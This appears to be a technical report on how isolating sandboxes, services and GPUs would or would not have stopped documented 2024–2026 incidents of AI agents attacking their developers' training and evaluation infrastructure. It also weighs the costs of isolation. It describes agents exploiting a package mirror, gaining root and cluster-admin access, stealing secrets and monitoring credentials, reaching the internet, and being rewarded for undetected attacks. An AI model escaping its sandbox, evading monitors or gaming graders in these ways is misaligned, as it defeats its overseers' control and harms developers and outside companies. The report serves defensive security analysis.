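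How well a penalty does this depends heavily on how often the developer detects the behaviour. In the earlier example of the impossible task, seven honest failures score 0 and the eighth attempt is an attack. If the grader misses the attack and gives it a reward of 1, the attack's advantage is +2.65. If the developer catches it and assigns −1, the advantage is −2.65. On average, training still reinforces the attack unless the developer catches it at least half the time. A harsher penalty would not change this, because replacing −1 with −10 increases the group's standard deviation in proportion and the advantage remains −2.65.

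Real groups are more complicated than the example, and OpenAI may use a different algorithm. But the example suggests that a developer who relies on penalties should worry more about missing attacks than about punishing them too mildly. It also suggests that a policy could learn to favour the kinds of attack that its developer's monitors miss.

### Do impossible tasks cause attacks?

The best figures on this question come from the ExploitGym evaluation. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model at OpenAI. These 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board in July. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

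Wijk and colleagues independently found much the same thing. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake, and many were already confident that it was impossible.

The 93% is not the share of attacks that impossible tasks cause. Agents that had solved their task had little reason to ask for help, so the board would have overrepresented difficult tasks even if all agents probed equally often. Difficult tasks also tend to take longer, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its products allow. A task that no model has solved may also be very hard rather than impossible.

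There are good reasons to expect a similar effect in training. The incidents involving the spreadsheet, the protein file, the social media post and the September search all began with a missing or failing resource, which fits the pattern OpenAI reported for probing in general. An impossible task may do more harm in training than in an evaluation, because a policy that gets around it by attacking can earn a large advantage.

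Other differences make the evaluation a poor guide to the size of the effect. ExploitGym asks models to break into software, so its agents are already thinking about exploits, while an agent working on a spreadsheet usually is not. Developers also have an ordinary reason to remove impossible tasks from training, because a group of rollouts that all fail uses processor time and teaches the model nothing. The ROME team checked that each task it built could be solved by running a known solution before accepting the task.

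Such checks are worthwhile, but a task that is solvable when the developer builds it may become impossible later because a server goes down or someone tightens a network rule. Detecting this from failures alone is slow. If a policy solves a hard task once in 100 attempts, all the rollouts in a group of eight will fail about 92% of the time, which looks the same as an impossible task. It would take about 300 failures in a row to be reasonably confident that the task was impossible rather than hard. The developer would find out much faster by running a known solution inside the restricted sandbox and repeating this during the training run.

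Impossible tasks are also unlikely to explain every attack. In the ROME case, no task required the tunnel or the mining. If that account is right, removing every impossible task would reduce the number of attacks but might not eliminate them.

### Would the production prompt work in training?

OpenAI's other figure on propensity is more encouraging. Models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with a product's software and instructions. Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that instructions matter. OpenAI reports that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, the lack of explicit rules on internet use may have contributed to an incident in the Institute's own evaluation. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets about 30 times less often when its task description more explicitly prohibited this.

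The hundredfold figure is preliminary, though. OpenAI says the rate "can" fall this far, but does not give the rate before or after. In one place it attributes the drop to the ChatGPT product and in another to Codex, its programming agent. The comparison changed both the surrounding software and the instructions, so it is unclear which caused the drop. If most of the effect came from the software, because it offered fewer tools or ended rollouts sooner, copying the instructions into a training run would achieve little.

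A developer could copy both. He et al. describe a growing practice of training a model inside the software it will run in once deployed, and several open frameworks now support this. Training therefore no longer has to use a bare, generic prompt, which removes one objection to carrying the result over.

The ROME team had built a system of this kind. Its agents could train inside iFlow CLI, the program through which customers use the finished model, which can intercept destructive commands. The violations still happened, but they are weak evidence against the approach because the team doesn't say whether the affected runs used iFlow CLI or what instructions the agents had.

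Whether the effect would last through training is also uncertain. If the policy earns reward while ignoring the instruction, it learns to ignore the instruction more often, but if training penalizes most violations, the policy should learn to follow it more often. The prompt could therefore become more or less effective over a run, depending on the grader and the monitors.

A developer can measure this by running the production prompt on a fixed set of broken tasks with decoy targets at regular checkpoints. If the rate stayed low throughout the run, that would be evidence that instructions can substitute for some isolation. OpenAI has not published measurements like these. Until someone does, the hundredfold drop supports using clear instructions in training, but it is weak grounds for leaving a known route out of the sandbox open.

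## Whether separate machines would have stopped the known attacks

The most detailed record of models attacking a developer's own infrastructure comes from OpenAI. In June and July 2026, its evaluation agents got much further into the company's systems than OpenAI has reported for any policy in training. The agents ran in the same container service that OpenAI used for training, so a policy with similar skills could probably have reached the same systems.

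### From the package mirror to a cluster

The sandboxes in these evaluations had no direct internet access, but they could contact an internal package mirror with a credential that many workloads shared. On 26 June, agents exploited an unknown flaw to turn this ordinary credential into an administrator's. OpenAI reports that another agent then created a lasting account on the mirror, and that by 29 June agents could run their own commands inside it. The boundary between the mirror's users and its administrators failed. No agent had to break out of its sandbox to cross that boundary, because the network rules allowed every sandbox to contact the mirror.

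The scanning alert came the next day, and staff let the run continue even though responders had worked out that agents were using the mirror as a message board and to get further into the network. Responders found the unauthorized account only eight days later, after the mirror's outage. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that its reasoning monitors flag unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied to the June alert, the run should have stopped on the first day.

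Responders brought a rebuilt mirror online early on 6 July. Within 47 hours, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw in it. On 9 July, two agents independently gained root access to the virtual machine beneath their sandbox. This crossed the boundary between a sandbox and its host but gained them less than the mirror did, because the outbound controls kept working.

Also from 9 July, an agent made the mirror store the agent's own software image under the name of a trusted one. Any workload that requested the trusted image could have received and run the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did run it. The boundary here was between what one workload may write and what others execute. On 13 July, agents took control of the mirror again and stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials.

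The deepest intrusions came on 19 July, in two separate runs. In one, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to leave the mirror's container and gain root access on the worker node, the machine underneath. In the other, a different internal model found the signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror anyone could read. It used what it found to regain administrator access, then gained administrator rights over a connected Kubernetes cluster and started a privileged workload there. The second model therefore got its access from the first, although OpenAI describes no training or task that they shared.

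Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud that could have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. By then the agents had read the secrets and taken over the node and the cluster. One agent had solved the evaluation's exercise three minutes before the responders began.

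OpenAI does not report that an agent accessed model weights or the machines that compute gradient updates. It later began to rekey the research model's checkpoints. This is a sensible precaution after the theft of so many secrets, but it does not show that an agent opened one. The most serious events have the least outside confirmation. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but the independent review by Wijk and colleagues covers only 26 June to 13 July and so leaves out the node and the cluster.

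### Five measures against thirteen attacks

Whether separation would have helped depends on what a developer separates. Five measures are worth comparing:

- **Separate processors:** generation and gradient updates run on different GPUs.
- **MicroVMs:** every sandbox has its own kernel, with network rules unchanged.
- **Separate hosts:** sandboxes run on machines that do nothing else, in a cluster with its own control plane, but can still contact shared services.
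- **No shared services:** a sandbox cannot contact any system that other workloads use, including the services that manage containers.
- **No internet:** neither the sandbox nor anything it can contact has a route out.

The last definition is stricter than the rule OpenAI had in July, which only denied sandboxes a direct connection.

In a 2024 attack described in ZME Science's *Chat GPT's new O1 model escaped its environment*, OpenAI's o1 model was attempting a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured interface for controlling containers on the test host and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. OpenAI said at the time that its infrastructure had stayed secure because it did not rely on the container boundary.

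The judgements in the table are inferences from published accounts. Nobody has published a rerun of these attacks with the measures in place. The judgements cover only the attacks themselves, not what the agents did afterwards.

| Attack | Separate processors | MicroVMs | Separate hosts | No shared services | No internet | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 starts its own container (2024) | No effect | No effect | Limited | Blocked | No effect | The sandbox could contact the control interface over the network |
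| ROME's tunnel and mining | No effect | Limited | Limited | No effect | Blocked | Sandboxes without GPUs could not mine on them; only network limits stop a tunnel |
| Notes between agents on the mirror (from May 2026) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocked | No effect | Agents wrote to a service that others could read |
| Internet access through the mirror, then the Hugging Face break-in (May, July) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocked | Blocked | The mirror could contact outside addresses |
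| Relay through a permitted web service (26 May) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocked | Blocked | The service gave access to live sites |
| Administrator control of the mirror (26 June, 13 July) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocked | No effect in June; limited in July | The July attack used files stored outside |
| Root on the virtual machine under a sandbox (9 July) | No effect | Limited | Limited | No effect | No effect | Another kernel adds an obstacle; reserved hosts leave less to reach |
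| Substituted image in the mirror (9 July) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocked | Blocked | The mirror fetched the image from outside and offered it to others |
| Root on the mirror's worker node (19 July) | No effect | Limited, if the mirror had one too | No effect | Blocked | Limited | Agents left the mirror's container, with the help of a published exploit |
| Administrator rights over a cluster (19 July) | No effect | No effect | Limited | Blocked | No effect | Control of the mirror led to the cluster; a cluster of their own would keep sandboxes out of its reach |
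| Questions sent through the name service (20 September) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocked | Blocked | The service forwarded queries to the internet |
| Attacks on real companies from Irregular's test environment | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocked | The models had a direct connection |
| Copied library and altered post during training | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | The target belonged to the task's own environment |

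This section omits an AISI evaluation because its published description mainly concerns instructions rather than technical boundaries. OpenAI reports 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of that test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The task prompt set that scope.

### Why the split between GPUs had no effect

Separate processors would have stopped none of the thirteen attacks, and removing shared services would have stopped nine. This suggests that isolating tool execution and the services it depends on would have helped much more than moving gradient updates to other GPUs. All the attacks began in code that the model ran through its tools, and none needed to pass through the software that generates text.

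The figure of nine overstates the benefit of removing shared services, however, because six of those attacks involved a single package mirror at OpenAI. If those six count as one, removing shared services blocks four of eight attacks. Removing internet access also blocks four of eight, plus part of what happened at the mirror, so the evidence doesn't settle which of these two measures matters more. The result for separate processors is much more certain, since they block none of the attacks however the cases are grouped.

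The two measures also protect different parties. If the mirror had no route to the internet, Hugging Face would have been safe, but the agents could still have taken over the mirror in June and probably moved on to OpenAI's own cluster. Anthropic's cases at Irregular posed little danger to the developer's training systems but harmed outsiders. A developer worried about its checkpoints should start with shared services, and one worried about third parties should start with the internet connection. Together, the two measures would have blocked eleven of the thirteen attacks.

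The known attacks may be a biased sample. Agents probably take the easiest route they find, which at OpenAI was often the mirror. Separate processors would limit only attacks through a text-generating server, and these might also leave traces where few people look. The record is therefore good evidence that splitting the GPUs should not come first, but weaker evidence that it will never help.

"Blocked" also means only that a route would have been closed, and the agent could still look for another. Rebuilding the mirror closed the paths that responders knew about, but agents found another within two days. After the September escape, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, raised this worry in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, asking whether OpenAI would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this" and restart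 training quickly.

This displacement makes microVMs more valuable than their column suggests. They would have blocked no attack outright, mostly because agents had no need to break out of the sandbox while the mirror was available. Once a developer removes the shared services, the sandbox boundary is one of the few things left to attack. OpenAI had thought a good deal about that boundary. The Stack describes a talk in which Bhardwaj, an engineer at the company, argued that microVMs were clearly better than containers for code written by agents. But according to The Stack, the company paid too little attention to a vulnerable connection across the boundary. OpenAI's account fits this criticism, since only the 9 July attacks on the virtual machine broke through a sandbox boundary.

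Eric Brandwine, an engineer and vice president at Amazon, took a similar view in SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. He said the incident had more to do with infrastructure and controls than with models "going rogue", and that security boundaries must be outside the agent's reasoning. Amazon sells infrastructure, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the table mostly supports it. The exception is the last row, where only a better task or grader would have helped.

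### Flaws that OpenAI's own attackers found

In exercises it reported in October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, with goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal security boundary, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

By this time OpenAI had removed the package mirror and many other connections. Business Standard reports that the agents still found flaws in almost all the services OpenAI had kept for metrics, logging and authentication. Outside the July record, this is the strongest evidence for the main finding, because the environment was different but the weak point was again a service that a sandbox or its host could contact.

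These services are harder to remove than a package mirror. A developer can replace the mirror by installing packages in advance, but Diario TI reports that OpenAI needs certain outside connections to operate and monitor its experiments. The measure that performs best in the table is therefore only partly available. A developer can get closer to it by letting only the host contact these services, not the code in the sandbox. This relies on the virtual machine to keep the sandbox separate from the host.

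But agents escaped from some virtual machines in the same exercises, and shared hardware let agents in separate sandboxes communicate. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has disclosed and fixed flaws in several of the virtual machines. An attacker who combined an escape with a flaw in a logging service would get past both the virtual machine's boundary and the restriction to the host. The table therefore rates microVMs as limiting an attack, never as blocking it.

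One discovery raises doubts about how independent such layers are. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool included in many other programs, such as Node.js, which runs server software, and Envoy, which relays network traffic. An attacker could use malicious data to run code on an affected system. Brotli's developers had fixed the fault in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version then, so anyone who installed every available update would still have had the flaw. Two barriers from different suppliers could have failed together if both contained Brotli, so the number of layers means little unless someone has checked what software they contain.

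The conditions strongly favoured the attackers. OpenAI told the agents to break out, gave them source code and configuration details, used its models with the best cyber skills, and devoted a vast amount of computing power to the search. The exercise is therefore a good guide to which flaws existed but not to how often a policy in training would find them, so a developer cannot turn "almost every service" into a probability of escape per rollout.

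These grounds don't justify discounting the results entirely. The agents of June and July had a hacking task, but nobody had told them to attack the mirror, and they still found several unknown flaws in it. OpenAI's help probably let its attackers find more flaws and find them sooner, but it is unlikely to be the only reason they found any.

According to The Straits Times, METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The two organizations said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

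### Links that separation adds

Separation could also make matters worse, because separate machines have to communicate over links that attackers can target. The best example is the package mirror, which OpenAI introduced to keep sandboxes off the internet and which became the agents' main way out. Monitoring carries a similar risk, because an isolated machine has to send its records somewhere, and the secrets stolen on 19 July included the credentials of monitoring sensors.

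Each kind of separation adds different links. Putting generation and updates on separate GPUs adds a link that carries the new weights to the generating servers after every update. If a one-terabyte model is copied to 64 servers after each of 1,000 updates, the link carries 64,000 copies of the model over the run. An intruder who could pose as a 65th server would receive the whole model as fast as the real servers do, and one more download might not look strange. Stealing the same model through a link sized for transcripts would take weeks. The risk is greater in systems that let rented machines join in the middle of a step and fetch the weights themselves.

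None of the thirteen attacks used the weight-transfer link. This is only weak evidence that the link is safe, because OpenAI's agents were mostly looking for answers to their tasks and had no obvious use for weights. But sandboxed code normally has no reason to contact the link, so a developer can block access to it with network rules more easily than access to a service that sandboxes need. Judged only against the known attacks, splitting the GPUs adds a valuable target without closing any route the attacks used. A developer may still have good reason to split them for speed, and should then limit which machines can fetch weights and count how often they do.

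Job scheduling is another concern, since separate pools need something to coordinate them. If one account can start work in both the sandbox cluster and the training cluster, whoever controls that account can bypass the separation. The closest real case is the attack of 19 July, when an agent with administrator rights used the cluster's control plane to start a privileged workload. The agents reached the control plane through the mirror, though, and a system that runs everything on the same machines also needs a scheduler. Separation makes this risk worse only if the developer gives the coordinator broad rights over both clusters.

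Moving the sandboxes to their own hosts adds a gateway for commands and results. That traffic exists in any layout, and a gateway confines it to one place where engineers can inspect it. Removing the package mirror adds a different link, because someone has to build images with the packages already installed and deliver them to the hosts. The substituted image of 9 July shows how an attacker could exploit that delivery. The substitution worked because a sandbox could influence the store that other workloads would pull images from. A developer can prevent this by giving sandboxes no way to change the store and having each host check an image against a fingerprint recorded when staff built it.

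Whether replacing several links with one gateway is worthwhile depends on how many links it removes and how similar they are. As an invented example, suppose sandboxes can contact four shared services, each with a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an agent will exploit during a run. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one service fails is about 18.5%. Replacing all four with one gateway would reduce the risk even if the gateway were three times as likely to fail as any one of them. But if all the risk comes from a single component that the four services share, they fail together, and the chance of any failure is only 5%. A gateway built on the same component would then be no safer than the services it replaced. This is why a small gateway with few components protects better than one assembled from the software it is meant to guard against.

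## What separation costs in hardware, speed and convenience

Putting generation and gradient updates on different GPUs would not have stopped any of the known attacks, but developers of large agents often do it because it can make training faster. A developer who already has separate machines for speed doesn't need to buy them again for security, but still has to pay for barriers between them and duplicate services, and loses convenient access. For a small run, though, the separate machines may be the largest expense.

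### Why separate processors sit idle

Suppose one training step needs 70*n* processor-seconds of generation and 30*n* of updates, and the developer has 2*n* identical processors. Suppose also that the work scales perfectly, so doubling the processors halves the time.

Under colocation, all the processors generate for 35 seconds and then compute updates for 15, so the step takes 50 seconds and no processor is idle.

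If the developer instead gives 1.4*n* processors to generation and 0.6*n* to updates, each job takes 50 seconds. In strict alternation, updates can't start until the whole batch of rollouts is complete, and the next batch can't start until the new weights are ready, so the step takes 100 seconds and every processor is idle half the time. Even the best split, about 1.21*n* to 0.79*n*, takes 96 seconds.

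The developer can avoid the waiting by having one pool generate the next batch while the other computes updates from the last. A step then finishes every 50 seconds, as under colocation, but the generators start each batch before the latest weights arrive. The policy therefore trains on samples from a slightly older version of itself.

| Arrangement | Processors for generation | Processors for updates | Time per step | Samples |
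|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocated | 2*n*, then none | none, then 2*n* | 50 s | fresh |
| Split, strict alternation | 1.4*n* | 0.6*n* | 100 s | fresh |
| Split, overlapped | 1.4*n* | 0.6*n* | 50 s | slightly stale |
| Split evenly, overlapped | *n* | *n* | 70 s | slightly stale |

Under these assumptions, separation can at best match the speed of colocation. In practice it can be faster, because the assumptions are wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that adding GPUs soon stops speeding up generation much but continues to speed up updates. If generation in the example got no faster beyond 1.4*n* processors, the colocated step would take 65 seconds and the overlapped one would still take 50.

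Separate pools can also use different hardware. Nvidia's H20 GPU costs about 35% as much as its H800 and reads memory faster, but does far less arithmetic per second. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On a mathematics task with long answers, the H20s took as little as 49% of the time the H800s needed. The H800s were faster on a game with many turns, taking as little as 53% of the H20s' time, because the model has to process a growing history at every turn. Coding agents also work over many turns, so the training runs that give a model the most opportunity to attack probably save the least from using cheap GPUs for generation.

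### Measured gains and their baselines

Four groups have measured the gains from separation when a system is designed around it. Zhong and colleagues and Gao and colleagues overlap the two jobs. *Weave* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strictly alternates them and fills the idle time with other training runs. RLBoost, a hybrid system by Wu, Liu and colleagues, adds cheap rented GPUs to a colocated cluster.

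| Measured by | Hardware | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, stale samples | 128 H800s | colocated systems | 1.30 to 2.66 times the throughput |
| Zhong and colleagues, fresh samples | 128 H800s | their own colocated system | 1.06 to 1.41 times the throughput |
| Zhong and colleagues, two data centres | H800s for updates, 32 H20s for generation | the same system in one data centre | 1.23 to 1.31 times the throughput for the same hardware cost |
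| Gao and colleagues | 96 H800s and 32 H20s | a colocated system with fresh samples, on 128 H800s | steps 2.05 times as fast |
| Gao and colleagues | 96 H800s and 32 H20s | two systems that already overlap, on 128 H800s | steps 1.35 and 1.31 times as fast |
| Wu, Cao and colleagues | up to 328 H800s and 328 H20s | colocation; plain separation | 1.38 times cheaper; 1.84 times cheaper |
| Wu, Liu and colleagues | reserved H100s plus interruptible GPUs | reserved GPUs only | 1.51 to 1.97 times the throughput; 28 to 49% more training per dollar |

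The largest figure, 2.66, overstates the effect of separation alone. Zhong and colleagues broke down the gain for a model with 72 billion parameters, which trained at 1.48 times the throughput of their colocated system. Better scheduling of long answers, which a colocated system could also use, first raised throughput by 8%. Separating the machines and streaming finished samples between them raised it by another 14%, and allowing stale samples raised it by a further 20%. In the comparison between data centres, which their abstract rounds up to 1.33, both systems were separated, so the result measures the benefit of cheaper hardware, not separation.

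The 2.05-fold speedup that Gao and colleagues report has a similar explanation. In the same experiment, a simpler system that overlapped generation with updates was 1.52 times as fast as the colocated one. The remaining factor of 1.35 came from matching tasks to GPUs and handling unfinished rollouts better. Their mixed hardware also cost about 17% less per hour than the baseline's, so the gain per dollar was larger than the gain in speed.

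All these measurements come from people testing their own systems, and Gao and colleagues rebuilt the competing systems in their own software. Researchers at Alibaba and StepFun, both of which train models, helped write three of the four papers. The results are good evidence that a well-designed separated system need not be slower than a colocated one, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the gain. None of the papers measures security.

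The measurements also depend on whether stale samples harm the model. Zhong and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with and without stale samples and got closely matching reward curves, though they do not claim this holds in general. Gao and colleagues found that samples one version old worked well, while allowing two versions slowed the later part of training. Wu, Cao and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy unacceptable for tasks that need fresh samples, and write that production training has converged on using fresh samples.

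Tianyuan Wu and Wei Gao co-wrote both Alibaba papers, which appeared at the same conference. Alibaba has also trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on slightly stale samples, using more than 3,000 GPUs. The disagreement is therefore probably about which tasks tolerate staleness, and a developer could find out whether a given task does with a small trial.

### Where colocation still wins

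Plain separation is expensive if a run needs fresh samples. Wu, Cao and colleagues replayed two weeks of Alibaba's training, which included 200 runs of models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Colocation cost $262,800 in GPU time. Giving each run its own separate pools for generation and updates cost $347,900, or 32% more, because idle time cost more than using cheaper GPUs for generation saved.

Small runs are also harder to split because GPUs come in whole numbers. With *n* = 4 in the earlier example, the developer has eight GPUs, often a single server, and would need to split them 5.6 to 2.4. The best whole-number split, five to three, takes 56 seconds per step even when overlapped, compared with 50 under colocation. The optimizer's data may also not fit on the three updating GPUs. A university group with one server therefore has little reason to split its GPUs.

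Gao and colleagues name several other conditions under which their design offers limited benefit. If all the GPUs are the same type, matching tasks to hardware gains nothing. If the run needs fresh samples or little computation, overlapping saves little. A developer without elastic computing capacity cannot move the grading elsewhere.

Separating generation from updates still leaves some GPUs idle in large runs. In Alibaba's 3,000-GPU run, which used five times as many GPUs to generate rollouts as to update the model, the updating GPUs spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for rollouts. The longest iteration took an hour and a half.

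### Savings that bring the neighbours back

Wu, Cao and colleagues make use of the idle time by sharing machines between training runs. While one run generates, another uses the updating GPUs, and then they swap. Each server keeps the data of several runs in main memory, because reloading it from disk can take more than two minutes. Their system handled the 200 runs for $188,800. About 60% of arriving runs joined generation and updating machines that other runs were already using, and fewer than a quarter needed a new group of machines.

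Sharing text-generating servers among several runs makes training cheaper, but it reintroduces the kind of sharing that a security team might want to remove. An attacker who controlled one of these servers could reach the weights of every run stored there. None of the known attacks began in a text-generating server, so the added risk may be small, but it would be inconsistent to separate machines for security and then share them with strangers.

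The same experiment gives a rough estimate of the cost of not sharing machines between runs. The cheapest arrangement without sharing, colocation, cost 39% more than the shared system. A developer could limit this cost by sharing machines only among runs of similar sensitivity, such as mathematics runs without tools.

RLBoost saves money differently, by moving part of generation to interruptible GPUs, which can be up to 90% cheaper than reserved ones. Generation took up to 73% of the time in a colocated system. This approach also conflicts with security, because each interruptible GPU receives a full copy of the weights and may be in another data centre or region. A developer who kept the weights on reserved machines would give up RLBoost's 28 to 49% gain in training per dollar.

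Separating machines for efficiency works best with many pools that are easy to join and share, while security calls for few connections and a short list of machines that may hold the weights. A developer that has already separated its machines for efficiency has paid for the hardware but may still have to give up some of the savings to make the layout more secure.

### Separate hosts and the cost of distance

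Moving the sandboxes to their own hosts looks cheap for large runs. Gao and colleagues already used two CPU clusters separate from the GPUs, one for software-engineering sandboxes and one for their other tasks. They isolated the sandboxes from each other for reliability, because hundreds of sandboxes writing to disk at once could otherwise exhaust a shared quota and cause a chain of failures.

They also found that sending data between a sandbox and the generating machines took 0.02 seconds per call on average and 1.4 seconds at most. At the average, a coding rollout with 50 turns would take one second longer. If a gateway that inspects the traffic added another 0.1 seconds per turn, the total delay would be six seconds, compared with several minutes for a whole training step in that setting.

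Moving the weights causes more delay. Copying new weights for a 32-billion-parameter model between clusters took 157 seconds when all other work had to wait. Gao and colleagues cut the delay to 9.6 seconds by sending the weights in the background. Zhong and colleagues report a delay of less than 10 seconds for a 72-billion-parameter model over a dedicated link. At two bytes per parameter, the whole model would take at least 14 seconds to cross such a link, so they presumably sent a more compact copy or counted only the time that training was held up.

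A developer has to make this transfer whenever generation and updates run in different clusters, whatever the reason. Moving only the sandboxes avoids it, because sandboxes exchange text and files with the generator and never need the weights. Moving the sandboxes is also more useful than separating generation from updates, since the known attacks began in tool execution.

### What a microVM adds

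*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes an agent sandbox built on Firecracker and gives Firecracker's start-up time as the low hundreds of milliseconds. If each of Amazon's 3.1 million coding sandboxes had taken an extra 0.3 seconds to start, the delays would have totaled about 258 hours. But the service creates only about 2.6 sandboxes a second, so on average fewer than one would have been starting up at any moment.

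The overhead matters more for short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026), which promotes a lightweight alternative to virtual machines, objects that preparing a container or microVM can take disproportionately long for a single 50-millisecond Python call. The objection is fair, since 0.3 seconds is six times as long as the call. A developer can reduce the overhead by starting one microVM per rollout and running all of that rollout's calls in it. Reusing a microVM across rollouts would save more time but would weaken the boundary by letting one rollout leave files for the next.

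A sandbox that starts quickly may still run a long build slowly. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software bugs with 32 H800s, and a step without failures took 366 seconds. Generation took 54% of that time, updates 23% and preparing the sandboxes 15%, which left about 8% for everything else, including running the policy's commands. If microVMs made the last two portions a fifth slower, to take a hypothetical figure, the step would take about 5% longer, or less if the system overlapped them with generation. Even a fairly slow sandbox therefore need not slow training by much when GPU work takes up most of the step.

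gVisor is a halfway solution that could be worse than a microVM for coding agents. It puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the sandbox and the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* describes gVisor's overhead as measurable, and *Sandlock* reports that it causes compatibility and performance problems with build tools. Coding agents use build tools constantly, so a developer should time real tasks before choosing gVisor over a microVM.

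Commercial use suggests that the overhead of microVMs is tolerable. According to *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, Amazon uses Firecracker for its Lambda and Fargate cloud services, and the companies E2B and Vercel use it to host agents' sandboxes. All three of these papers promote their own sandboxes, so their comparisons are not independent. The cost also depends on what a developer already rents, since Amazon's training team would have needed bare-metal servers or nested virtual machines.

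### Duplicate services

Removing every shared service would slow training, because some of them exist to make it faster. At Alibaba, long failures in preparing sandboxes affected 7 of 60 iterations of the large run, mostly because of trouble fetching task images. In a smaller test, steps with such failures took 513 seconds instead of 366. If one step in ten failed this way, the average step would be about 4% slower. Gao and colleagues fixed the problem by adding an internal image store with a cache in front of it, and more than 99.99% of preparations then succeeded.

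OpenAI's experience shows how dangerous such a store can become if sandboxes can write to it. The developer can keep most of the speed by giving the sandboxes their own read-only copy, and can treat the package mirror and the log store similarly.

The hardware for duplicate services is probably cheap. Wu, Cao and colleagues assume an H800 costs $5.28 an hour, so 3,000 of them would cost $15,840 an hour. If the duplicate services needed twenty ordinary servers at $5 an hour each, which is a guess, they would add $100 an hour, or 0.6%. The larger expense is the labour of patching and monitoring two copies of everything, and a neglected duplicate could be less secure than a single well-maintained original.

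Graders that use a language model are the exception, because they need GPUs. Gao and colleagues reserved four of 32 GPUs for such a grader and found that it kept them busy only 7.4% of the time. In a separate test with 16 GPUs, they moved grading to a shared internal service, which freed four GPUs for generation and cut average rollout time from 158 seconds to 77. A developer who used a private grader for every run would give up most of that gain. Sharing a grader may be acceptable if it only reads text and executes nothing, although several runs would then depend on it.

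### An offline web and slower debugging

OpenAI has not published what its offline copy of the web cost. Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. A billion saved pages at 100 kilobytes each would take up 100 terabytes, which is modest for a company that trains frontier models. Simulated applications need much more work, because engineers have to build them, keep them realistic and check that the tasks still have solutions. If models trained this way do worse on the live web, the lost performance could outweigh the engineering expense.

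OpenAI also has to keep checking that the offline environment is really offline. In the October statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, the company says it has reserved "substantial compute" for continuous attacks on its own systems, but gives no figure. Processors running these tests cannot train models at the same time. For the 3,000-GPU cluster above, every 1% reserved for testing would cost about $1.4 million a year.

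Lost access is harder to price because it takes up people's time. When a rollout fails in an open cluster, a researcher can log in to the sandbox, install a missing package and compare a saved web page with the live one. In an isolated cluster, the researcher may have to request a new image, wait for someone to approve it and reproduce the failure elsewhere. If this took 15 minutes of each researcher's working day, it would use about 3% of their time. At a company where thousands of researchers change the training environments, that would be equivalent to losing dozens of them.

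Steven Adler objects to air-gapping mainly because of this kind of burden. The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, dates his objection to October 2026 and summarizes it as a warning of heavy overhead. His doubt about a company acting alone would not apply if its competitors accepted similar delays, because no company would then fall behind as a result of them.

The anonymous security engineer at OpenAI also resented the suggestion that isolation is easy. According to the Greek site InfoCom, he complained that almost every post he wrote drew five to ten comments about sandbox security or simply disconnecting the models, which he thought showed how little the public understood about training. He is probably right that isolation is difficult, but he was defending his employer's practices and is not a neutral judge of whether it is too expensive.

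### What the pauses cost

Weak isolation causes delays too, as OpenAI found in 2026. *Path to Astra* reports that in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until 28 August. A second pause followed the escape of 20 September and ended on 1 October. It lasted 11 days if OpenAI stopped everything at once, and somewhat less if parts of the work continued at first. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

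Together, OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days, or nearly 7% of a year. A permanent 7% slowdown would lose about as much training time each year. At the H800 price above, 3,000 idle GPUs would cost $4.2 million over 11 days, and OpenAI's frontier cluster is probably much larger. But the pauses covered only part of the company's work, and during the second one OpenAI used some of its processors to search for flaws.

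Besides the pauses, OpenAI rebuilt a compromised cluster and abandoned the training of the model that escaped in September. For comparison, a week-long run on 3,000 H800s would cost about $2.7 million in GPU time, and a developer that abandoned it on the last day would lose nearly all of that. The engineers who rebuild a cluster and replace its stolen credentials also have to stop their other work.

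Separation would not have prevented all of these costs. A stricter network rule, which needs almost no hardware, would have closed the September route. The developer might have paused anyway for other reasons, such as Astra's growing ability to attack computers, but separation could have made the pause smaller. When many runs share an environment, a flaw that the model finds in one rollout can force the developer to stop all of them. Separate environments would let the other runs continue if the developer could quickly confirm that their environments did not have the same flaw.

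## What developers' security commitments require

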